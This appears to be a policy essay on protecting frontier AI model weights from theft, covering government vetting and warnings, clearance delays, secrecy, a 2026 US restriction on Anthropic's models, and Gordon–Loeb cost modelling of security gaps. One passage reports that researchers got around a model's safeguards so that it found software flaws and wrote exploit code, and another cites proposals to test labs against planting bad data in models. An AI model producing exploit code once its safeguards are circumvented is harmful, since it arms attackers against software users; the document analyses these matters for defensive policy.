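That is true of some attacks, but the known failures don't demonstrate it well. A House committee concluded that OPM could have delayed or even prevented the theft of its files with basic controls it was already supposed to have. Shared passwords at the CIA and unsupervised night shifts in Massachusetts were also simple problems. These cases are better evidence that large organisations neglect their own rules, which AI labs do too.

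Supporters reply more convincingly that a lab deciding whether to accept help should compare its security with and without that help. OPM's carelessness doesn't make an NSA warning about a compromised router less useful. The public record also makes agencies look worse than they are, because leaks become news while many foiled operations stay secret, though it omits thefts that nobody has noticed.

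Still, the record suggests that government inputs alone would not close the gap. Teixeira leaked even though he had passed an investigation, worked in a secure building and risked a long prison sentence. A lab with all these protections would still need to limit each person's access and respond to odd behavior, both of which it can do without the government.

Government help can make a lab less safe if it gives thieves a new way in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab working alone has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that government help cuts this to 12%. In return, an agency gets a copy of the model to test. If the agency has an independent 3% chance of losing its copy, the total risk is about 15%, but if that chance is 10%, the total is about 21%, which is worse than working alone. Warnings and name checks add little risk of this kind, because the weights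 never leave the lab.

### Slow clearances

A lab that relies on security clearances may wait months for them. ClearanceJobs reported in 2026 that a first Top Secret clearance for someone in the defence industry took 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

The government gives a lower figure, but it covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a progress report on vetting reform, puts the average Top Secret investigation at 57 days. Even if every industry investigation took 57 days instead of 97, the whole process would still take 203 days. The data may also be unreliable. GAO, Congress's auditor, cites a 2023 review that found several of seven intelligence organisations did not accurately record how long clearances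 took.

The delay would matter most if labs needed a clearance for everyone who could enter a weight enclave alone. A lab with 50 such posts might replace ten people a year. If each replacement waited 243 days for a clearance, six or seven posts would be empty at any time. The lab could not fill them from a reserve of cleared staff, because keeping one is banned. It could use escorts or interim clearances, but either would weaken the protection that full clearances are meant to provide.

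### Losing foreign researchers

Government security rules often treat foreigners differently, and the labs employ many of them. Before the June 2026 executive order on AI, officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from using frontier models. Just Security, citing The Information, says objections from the industry kept the proposal out of the order.

Less drastic rules also disrupt labs' work. A foreign researcher who needs an individual export licence must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. A lab can manage this if it affects only a few people who run weapons-related tests, but a whole research team could lose months of work, and some of its members might leave.

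Losing foreign researchers could also damage the security that the rules are meant to provide. Just Security cites a finding that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. A rule that drove many of them back to China would give Chinese labs some of the knowledge that spies would otherwise have to steal.

### Secrecy

Secrecy holds back research, which is easy to overlook because nobody sees the work that doesn't happen. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it classified until 1997 and did little with it. Academics in the United States discovered the same ideas independently and began publishing them in 1976. Other researchers then found flaws, improved the methods and built the systems that now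 protect online payments.

A lab that accepted government rules for its research could face a similar problem, though the labs already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. Classification would be harder to undo than commercial secrecy, because a company can decide for itself to publish a method or tell another lab about a dangerous flaw, but it cannot declassify information on its own authority.

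Outsiders would also find it harder to check what a lab claims. Months after the Warner statement, the public still could not tell which systems the agencies had tested or what conditions they had set. According to Conner, it was unclear in October who could see the administration's framework for reviewing models, and whether labs that followed it could still share models with foreign governments. If a lab's defences became classified, an employee who thought the lab was exaggerating them could risk prosecution by telling a journalist.

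Some secrecy is justified, since a published list of a lab's weaknesses would help thieves. But a lab can keep its alarm codes secret and still let outsiders see which standard it follows, who inspected it and whether it passed.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

When a lab depends on the government for its security, officials gain power over it because they can withhold that help. The clearest example so far of officials using power over a lab shows how fast they can act and how little a company can do about it, though that case did not involve security help.

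Relations were already bad. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners.

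An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Officials were worried because another company claimed to have got round the safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to the models and setting penalties for disobeying. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. The restrictions on Anthropic were therefore partly due to weaknesses in the agencies that were supposed to be able to protect it.

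Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the danger. The company cut off every customer that night.

The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight it tested could write the same code. Anthropic is an interested party, but its account had outside support. More than 100 security specialists signed a letter, quoted by the Associated Press, that described the Mythos models as "quite good" at such work but "not uniquely good".

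The legal basis was also shaky. Commerce used a procedure that lets it tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Commerce cited covers military intelligence users in certain countries, while Commerce's letter covered almost all foreigners everywhere. It is also doubtful that Anthropic was releasing controlled technology, since Fable's users get answers to their questions but never see the weights or code.

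The doubtful legal basis for the controls gave Anthropic little protection. Another firm challenged the letter in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A lab that can't sell its best product has strong reasons to negotiate rather than wait for a judge. Anthropic had also filed for a stock market listing, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would worry that the government could switch off its models.

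By the end, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had promised the government earlier access to important new models, dedicated staff, computing power for tests and advance copies of its threat reports. Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation, and the company may have wanted to make the others anyway. But nearly all of them are things Anthropic will do for the government, and the list includes no promise from the government to provide counterintelligence or help with vetting in return.

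The letter may also have influenced other labs. Hyperdimensional noted that by late June OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a few American companies at the government's request.

A more favourable reading is that officials saw what they thought was an urgent danger and, without a suitable law, used the closest one they had. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and found it hard to tell whether officials were motivated by safety or dislike of the company. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open process set out in law.

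Labs have some bargaining power too. The NSA was hosting about six Anthropic engineers to help it use Mythos, despite the Pentagon's label, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of *Financial Times* reporting (2026). An agency that needs a lab's model will hesitate before cutting the lab off. A small company with nothing the NSA wants would have much less protection.

A lab can limit its exposure to a withdrawal of government help by choosing which kinds to rely on. If an agency stopped sending warnings, the lab would still have its guards, filters and locked enclaves. But if the agency withdrew clearances from the only people allowed to handle the weights, work could stop within a day. A sensible agreement would require notice before the government withdrew essential help, and would let the lab switch to private vetting in the meantime. The partnerships that President Trump ordered in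 his June memorandum could include such terms, but the memorandum doesn't require them.

### What would show that help works

The case for government help at AI labs rests mainly on expert judgement and individual examples. In what may be the best public example, an aviation engineer's employer worked with the FBI to trap the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun. That operation almost certainly prevented some thefts, but we can't tell from one success how often such help works. OpenAI found the recorder on its own, and the agencies reportedly had a warning that never reached Nvidia.

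Defence contractors have had government vetting and inspections for decades, but their recorded violations don't show how well these measures prevent theft. *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*, k4i's analysis of official data, counts 815 security violations at cleared contractors in the 2025 fiscal year. In almost 59% of them, classified information had ended up on an unclassified system. Most of the violations may have led to no theft. Companies outside the clearance system don't have to report such mistakes, so there is no comparable count for them.

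Even a count of thefts could mislead, because labs with better security detect more of them. Suppose a lab without government help suffers ten thefts and notices two, while a similar lab with help suffers five and notices four. The lab with help would appear to have twice as many thefts when it actually had half as many.

There are also too few labs for their record to show soon whether help works. Suppose six labs each have a 10% chance of a serious theft every year, and help would halve it. Over five years, the six would suffer three thefts on average without help and one and a half with it. But the chance that they would suffer one or none is 18% without help and only 55% with it, so a good result could easily be luck.

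Agencies and labs could learn more by measuring the steps that lead to a theft. They could record how many warnings arrived, how many included details the lab could check, and how long the agency had known about each threat before it called. If most warnings were vague, or concerned intruders the lab had already found, the partnership would be adding little. They could also run the same simulated attack on a lab before and after it received help. To separate the effect of the help from improvements the lab would have made anyway, they could first help half of its sites, chosen at random, and then test all the sites again before helping the rest.

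Someone other than the lab and the agency should judge the results, because both would want to report success. Former officials complained to Congress in July that the intelligence agencies were giving too little attention to AI companies, so the evaluator might start by counting the useful warnings the agencies send.

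## What a dollar figure for the security gap can show

Boards and legislators usually want to know what a problem would cost to fix. For lab security, that figure is the dollar gap, which is required spending minus actual spending. Both numbers are hard to find, and a figure for required spending may not exist for the highest levels of protection.

### Required minus actual

The main published estimate of required spending is the "tens of billions" of dollars that Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 data centres would take. He gives no breakdown, so the estimate doesn't separate security from other costs. A frontier AI data centre is expensive even with ordinary security, so the relevant figure is the extra cost. If an ordinary site cost $30 billion and an SL5 version cost $36 billion (both figures are invented), the extra security would cost $6 billion. The government would own these sites under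 Nevo's plan, so subtracting a lab's security budget from his figure would also mix public and private money.

In 2024, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That implies costs of about $15 billion, a third of which would be $5 billion a quarter, or $20 billion a year. This is probably too high, because much of a lab's budget now goes on computing power, and the cost of vetting the people who guard the weights doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips the lab rents.

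The frontier labs do not appear to publish what they spend on security. Outsiders can estimate a few items, such as the $7 million to $17 million a year that Anthropic's 2026 counterintelligence recruits probably cost. To calculate a total, a lab would have to decide what counts as security spending. An engineer who rebuilds the login system makes spying harder, but the lab might have wanted a better login system anyway.

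At least one lab could afford a large security bill. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A $30 billion security programme would use almost a quarter of the cash but equal less than 4% of the computing commitments. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden sabotage of AI models, lists limited resources among the constraints on labs' security teams, but at a company this rich, specialists and time are probably scarcer than cash.

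Even with both numbers, someone could get the subtraction wrong by mixing one-off and yearly costs. A building is bought once, while salaries recur every year, and equipment wears out or goes out of date. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) models security spending, and the rate at which security assets lose value affects its results. For example, a $1 billion facility that lasts ten years costs about $100 million a year, before interest and running costs. Subtracting a lab's annual budget of $200 million from the full $1 billion would give a meaningless "gap" of $800 million, because the budget covers one year and the facility's price covers ten.

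The lab may also be spending its money on the wrong things. If a target requires $500 million of protection and the lab spends $300 million, but $100 million of that goes on measures the target doesn't need, the lab still has $300 million of protection to buy, even though its spending is only $200 million below the requirement.

Strict security rules can slow a lab's research, and this may be their largest cost even though it may never appear in a security budget. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on research and gets 10% less done on an isolated network, it loses research worth about $500 million a year. Anthropic's experiments with isolated prototypes may therefore be a better guide to the full cost of SL5 than a builder's quote.

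### The Gordon–Loeb model

How much a lab must spend depends on how much protection it wants, and it can buy too much as well as too little. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard method for finding the right amount.

Their model needs four quantities. *L* is the loss from a theft multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. *v* is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and *z* is the extra spending. *S(z)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after that spending. The net benefit of spending *z* is then:

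(*v* − *S(z)*) × *L* − *z*

The net benefit of security spending is the expected loss it prevents minus its price. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company should therefore keep spending until the next dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. More spending would still make the information safer, but it would cost more than it saved.

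Here is an example with invented numbers. A lab expects an attempt on its weights and would lose $10 billion if it succeeded. The chance of success starts at 64% and follows one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas:

*S(z)* = 64% ÷ (1 + *z* / $100 million)

The first $100 million halves the risk to 32%, but the next $100 million reduces it only to about 21%. The best budget is $700 million, which reduces the risk to 8%.

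Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad families of such formulas, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The lab in the example expects to lose $6.4 billion if it does nothing, so its $700 million is well below that ceiling. The 37% isn't comparable to Ladish's one third, which is a share of a company's whole budget.

The 37% ceiling does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that fit the model's assumptions but in which the best budget approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it could approach 100%. In those cases, the risk falls almost in a straight line until the protection is complete, so it is worth spending enough to complete it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that mathematicians later proved the 37% limit for many other formulas, but a lab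 would need to know which kind of formula describes its own defences before relying on that limit.

SL5 fits the model poorly for a related reason: Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy security a little at a time, with no large fixed costs. A partly shielded room protects very little, and a network is either connected to the internet or it isn't. A lab might spend hundreds of millions of dollars before the risk from a top state fell noticeably.

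Gordon and Loeb also said they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume that a company cares only about average results, and so would be indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. A lab that could go bankrupt would care about the difference, and a government worried about a war would care even more.

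### When money stops reducing the risk

The most important assumption here is that a company can bring the risk as close to zero as it likes by spending enough. That assumption fails if only a government can deal with part of the risk, because the company can't remove that part however much it spends.

Suppose that 28 percentage points of the 64% in the example do not respond to the lab's spending. The other 36 points respond as before, so the formula becomes:

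*S(z)* = 28% + 36% ÷ (1 + *z* / $100 million)

The best budget falls from $700 million to $500 million, and the remaining risk rises from 8% to 34%. The lab should spend less even though it is in far more danger, because its money can do less. Gordon and Loeb considered this case in a footnote and found that their 37% ceiling still held. The ceiling in fact applies only to the part of the loss that spending can reduce, so it is lower for a lab with a large unavoidable risk.

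In this example, a lab that spends the right amount from its own point of view still has a one-in-three chance of losing its weights. A large remaining risk therefore doesn't prove that a lab has spent too little on security.

A government could object that $10 billion is only the company's loss and that the country would lose far more. If the total were $100 billion, the best budget would rise to about $1.8 billion, but the risk would fall only from 34% to 30%. A subsidy or rule that made the lab account for the country's whole loss would therefore more than triple the lab's spending but leave most of the risk in place.

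### Five ways to steal a model

A single risk figure does not show where the floor comes from, so it helps to look at each route of attack separately. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, a foreign service has five independent ways to steal a lab's weights in a given year. Three of them, perhaps software, stolen passwords and a careless contractor, each have a 20% chance of success, which the lab can cut to 2% by spending money.

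The lab's spending doesn't affect the other two. One, with a 20% chance of success, might be an employee whose link to a foreign intelligence service appears only in an agency's files. The other, with a 10% chance, might be an equipment flaw that only secret intelligence would reveal.

The total risk is one minus the product of the chances that each attempt fails. At the start this is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 63%.

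| Situation | Three routes the lab can reduce | Two routes it cannot | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 20% each | 20% and 10% | 63% |
| The lab spends | 2% each | 20% and 10% | 32% |
| The lab closes its three routes completely | 0% each | 20% and 10% | 28% |
| Only the government acts | 20% each | 5% and 3% | 53% |
| Both act | 2% each | 5% and 3% | 13% |

Suppose the lab's board asks what it would cost to cut the total risk to 15%. Without the government's help, no amount of spending is enough, because the risk stays at 28% even if the lab completely blocks its three routes. With the government's help, the lab has to cut the risk from each of its three routes to about 2.7%. If cutting one route to 2% costs $100 million, cutting all three to 2.7% costs a little under $300 million.

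The lab's own defences are the same in both cases, but it can afford to reach the target only with the government's help. Without that help, no amount of its own spending would be enough. A report that put the gap at $300 million without mentioning the government would be badly wrong for a lab that had to act alone.

The result also depends on how effective the government's help is. If the government cut the two fixed routes only to 10% and 6%, the floor would be slightly above 15%, and again no amount of spending would meet the target.

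Nobody has measured the real percentages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted one, arguably two, earlier cases in which a leading model leaked permanently, but Meta and Mistral had already shared those models with outsiders. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because there are few labs and a good spy may steal a model unnoticed.

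Treating the routes as independent is another simplification. A thief who steals a password can use it to study the staff, and a foreign service will look for the weakest point rather than try every route equally. If the thief makes one attempt by the easiest route, the risk starts at 20%. It stays there if only the lab spends its $300 million, because the thief can still use the hidden employee, or if only the government helps, because the lab's own three routes are still open. If both act, the risk falls to 5%.

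### What labs and governments should do differently

A lab might keep its security budget small because it concludes from all this that defending itself against China is hopeless. That could be rational if a top state were the only threat. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the best budget can be zero. In their illustrative example, spending is worthwhile only when the starting risk is between about 10% and 70%.

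But a lab has more than one enemy. Suppose a $200 million programme cuts a top state's chance of a successful theft from 90% to 89%. If that theft would cost the company $10 billion, the programme prevents only $100 million of expected loss. Suppose it also cuts a criminal gang's chance from 30% to 5%, and a theft by the gang would cost $2 billion. That prevents another $500 million of expected loss, so the lab should buy the programme because of the gang, even though it hardly reduces the risk from the state.

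IAPS's *After Mythos* concludes that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. Criminal groups have far less money than states, and no embassies or spy satellites. A lab that criminals can rob has almost certainly not bought all the useful protection it could, regardless of what a top state could do to it.

Government help can also make the lab's own spending more effective. In the five-route example, the lab's $300 million cuts the total risk by 31 percentage points without government help and by almost 40 points with it. The government's help cuts the risk by 10 points if the lab has not spent its money and by 19 points if it has. Each side's effort reduces the risk more when the other also acts, because blocking one route does little good when the thief can use another.

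A lab would therefore be making a mistake if it waited for the government before spending anything, and so would a government that helped a careless lab. An agency could ask a lab to fix its ordinary security before receiving scarce help. In return, the lab could ask for a firm date for that help, so that it doesn't build an expensive facility and then wait years for the name checks that make it worthwhile.

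Some help reduces private spending instead. If the threat of sanctions halves the number of attempted thefts, each dollar of defence prevents half as much expected loss. In the earlier example with the 28% floor, the lab's best budget would drop from $500 million to about $320 million. That is a good outcome, but someone who tracked only the lab's spending might think the lab had become careless. A warning about a software flaw also makes the lab's own filters less valuable if they would have blocked attacks using that flaw anyway.

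Inputs that a lab can't buy still use public resources. An analyst who studies threats to AI labs can't study threats to Taiwan at the same time, and an investigator who checks a lab's applicants has to leave other cases for later. If a theft would cost $10 billion, the 19-point reduction from government help is worth $1.9 billion a year to a lab that has already done its part. That benefit might easily justify the public resources used.

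The government could charge the labs for the work of protecting them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates. Paying a fee would not give a lab the power to do the work itself. Washington could charge the labs even if it accepted the national responsibility for lab security that Feldman and colleagues propose.

### Does everything have a price?

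An economist might reply that the labs could buy this protection if they offered enough money. The labs are rich, which gives them many ways to get what they want.

Labs can hire people from the intelligence agencies, though those people lose access to current secrets when they leave. Labs can also buy intelligence from private firms. Constantin cites the head of one such firm, Strider, who thinks foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries. Private firms work largely from public and commercial records, which can reveal that an applicant once worked at a Chinese military laboratory, but not what an intelligence officer told headquarters last week. A lab could buy a defence contractor that already has cleared staff, but it could not then request clearances for its own engineers merely because they guard commercial weights.

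Lobbying is a stronger example, because it can change the law. A lab could campaign for access to FBI records or for an exception to employment law. If a $50 million campaign had a 20% chance of succeeding in each two-year Congress, a lab that spent $150 million over six years would still be slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. Its rivals would benefit from any new law without paying for the campaign, so each lab has a reason to leave the lobbying to the others. Even if the campaign succeeded, the lab would have paid for persuasion, and the government would still have to provide the protection.

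A lab could also move. Leaving California would free it from some of that state's rules on employment and background checks, but federal law on lie detectors, wiretaps and hacking would still apply. If it moved abroad, it would depend on another country's police and intelligence agencies, which may know less about Chinese operations or may want the model for themselves. It might also need American permission to take its chips, and many of its researchers would refuse to go.

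A better version of the objection is that a lab can always reduce its risk by giving up something other than money. Gordon and Loeb mention a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly safe but useless. A lab could likewise eliminate the risk of theft at almost no cost by deleting its weights.

Labs have options between burial and business as usual. According to The Cipher Brief, some experts believe that today's commercial products cannot protect internet-connected systems from states. A lab can disconnect the system, which closes many routes of attack without government help but prevents the lab from selling the model online.

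The floor in the example therefore depends on how the lab wants to use its model and on the technology and laws of the time. Better chips or a research method that needs fewer people near the weights might lower it. "No private price" is accurate only in the sense that no sum the lab could pay today would let it both reach the target and carry on with its normal work. That is usually the sense that matters to someone planning next year's budget.

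### Better ways to report the dollar gap

The simplest fix is to call the figure a lower bound. A lab might report that it needs at least $300 million, the price of everything on its list that it can buy. The figure is easy to calculate, but people tend to repeat the number and forget the words "at least". In the five-route example, a lab that spent the $300 million would still face a 32% risk.

The figure may not be a minimum. Government help sometimes replaces private spending instead of adding to it. A lab that could have its staff checked against intelligence files might spend less on monitoring them for signs of trouble. Its total spending could then be lower than the "lower bound" it had calculated without government help.

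A conditional figure is more informative. The lab would report that reaching 15% costs $300 million if an agency checks its staff and warns it about compromised equipment, and that it cannot reach 15% without this help. The conditions should be specific, since "government support" could range from a monthly newsletter to an agent in the building. For example, the lab might specify that the agency will check 50 people a year and give an answer within 60 days.

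The conditional figure doesn't include the chance that the conditions will be met. The lab can't average the two prices to account for that chance, because one of them doesn't exist, but it can average the risks. If it spends its $300 million and has an even chance of getting the help, its expected risk is about 23%, halfway between 13% with the help and 32% without it. A board that cannot accept 23% has to consider what it would do if the help never came, perhaps delay the model or keep it offline.

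Separate accounts for private and public spending would show who has to pay. The lab's account would include its guards, networks and lost working time, and the government's would include its investigators, testing teams and any sites it owned. Nevo's tens of billions would belong mainly in the government's account. Separate accounts would also prevent a lab from appearing to close a gap cheaply by moving the cost to taxpayers.

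Some of the most important help would hardly appear in either account. Changing a sentence in an employment statute costs the Treasury almost nothing but might let a lab investigate the people it trusts most. A secret warning might take an agency one phone call, but if the enemy works out where it came from, the agency could lose a source that took ten years to recruit. Other spending would be hard to assign to one account. *AI Integrity* suggests using government purchasing power to encourage better security, in which case public money could pay for work that appears in the lab's budget.

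### Measures other than money

Officials could act more easily on a list of the capabilities each lab lacks than on a figure of $300 million, and the list would not depend on prices. Its entries might include that nobody has checked the custodians of the weights against intelligence files, that the accelerators can't resist physical attack, and that no agency has agreed to warn the lab of any planned theft it learns about. Each missing capability would be listed with who can supply it.

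But a list doesn't show which items matter most. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank work on AI security, the order depended heavily on whether the question was about importance or cost-effectiveness. The experts ranked a national deterrence strategy first for importance, but it was not among the six most cost-effective projects. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Crossing ten small items off a list might also look like progress even if the one that a foreign service would exploit remained.

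One could also estimate what a theft would cost the attacker. This is the right focus, since a defence is meant to make theft harder. Willemson suggested adding the attacker's costs to the Gordon–Loeb model but pointed out that nobody knew how much a dollar spent on defence would add to them. For example, a $10 million firewall might delay a spy who has a password less than a $10 lock would delay a burglar.

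The attacker's cost depends on the cheapest route that works. If a lab raises the price of breaking into its software from $20 million to $200 million, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit a custodian for $5 million, stealing the model still costs $5 million. Because states reuse their tools, even an accurate price for one operation would not show how many more a service could afford. A state that expects the model to help it win a war may hardly care about the price.

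AI is changing some of these prices quickly. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied the large American technology companies that got early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Compared with Chinese and Russian companies without access, these companies more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws, reported about half as many in these companies' code and more in other companies' code.

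If attackers behave like those researchers, they may also move to easier targets, including a lab's smaller suppliers. A January estimate of the cost of hacking a lab, even if right at the time, could be wrong by summer. Mosk's results also show why it is hard to judge whether defenders are winning. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds because defenders were finding many more flaws that nobody had attacked. Finding those flaws is useful, but the number that attackers exploited within a month did not change.

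Simulated attacks come closer to measuring whether a thief would get in, which is what people care about. The results are hard to compare between labs, because one tester may have had a week and another six months. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a common specification for the most demanding tests as the second most cost-effective project. Some of the authors work for a company that sells such tests, but labs would be difficult to compare without a common specification.

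Testers can also miss the routes that only a government can use or detect. In the five-route example, private testers who tried the lab's own three routes after it had spent its money would find about a 6% chance of a successful attack, when the true risk would be 32%. Government testers could try more of the remaining routes. *AI Integrity* proposes that intelligence agencies attack the labs' infrastructure while private specialists try to plant bad data in the models.

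A few tests cannot rule out a serious weakness. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success for each attempt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A lab would need about 150 failed attempts in a row to bring that figure down to 2%, and no intelligence agency would send that many teams.

The last alternative is to measure the gap in time. Thiergart and colleagues set a six-month target for turning on SL5, which outsiders can understand without knowing any prices. How far a lab is from that target depends on its slowest step. If new chips take three years, a building takes two and vetting takes eight months, a lab that starts everything today will be ready in about three years. Doubling the construction budget might finish the building sooner, but the lab would still have to wait for the chips.

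The lab also has to know when it will need the protection. If it expects to automate most of its research in 2028 and can reach SL5 in 2029, it has a one-year gap. It could close that gap by speeding up its defences or by slowing its research, but a dollar figure would not suggest the second option.

An estimate in years is easy to get wrong, particularly when part of the work depends on an unsolved research problem or an act of Congress. It also doesn't show how much risk the lab faces in the meantime, or whether the finished defences will work. But a board can use it to see which decisions can't be postponed.
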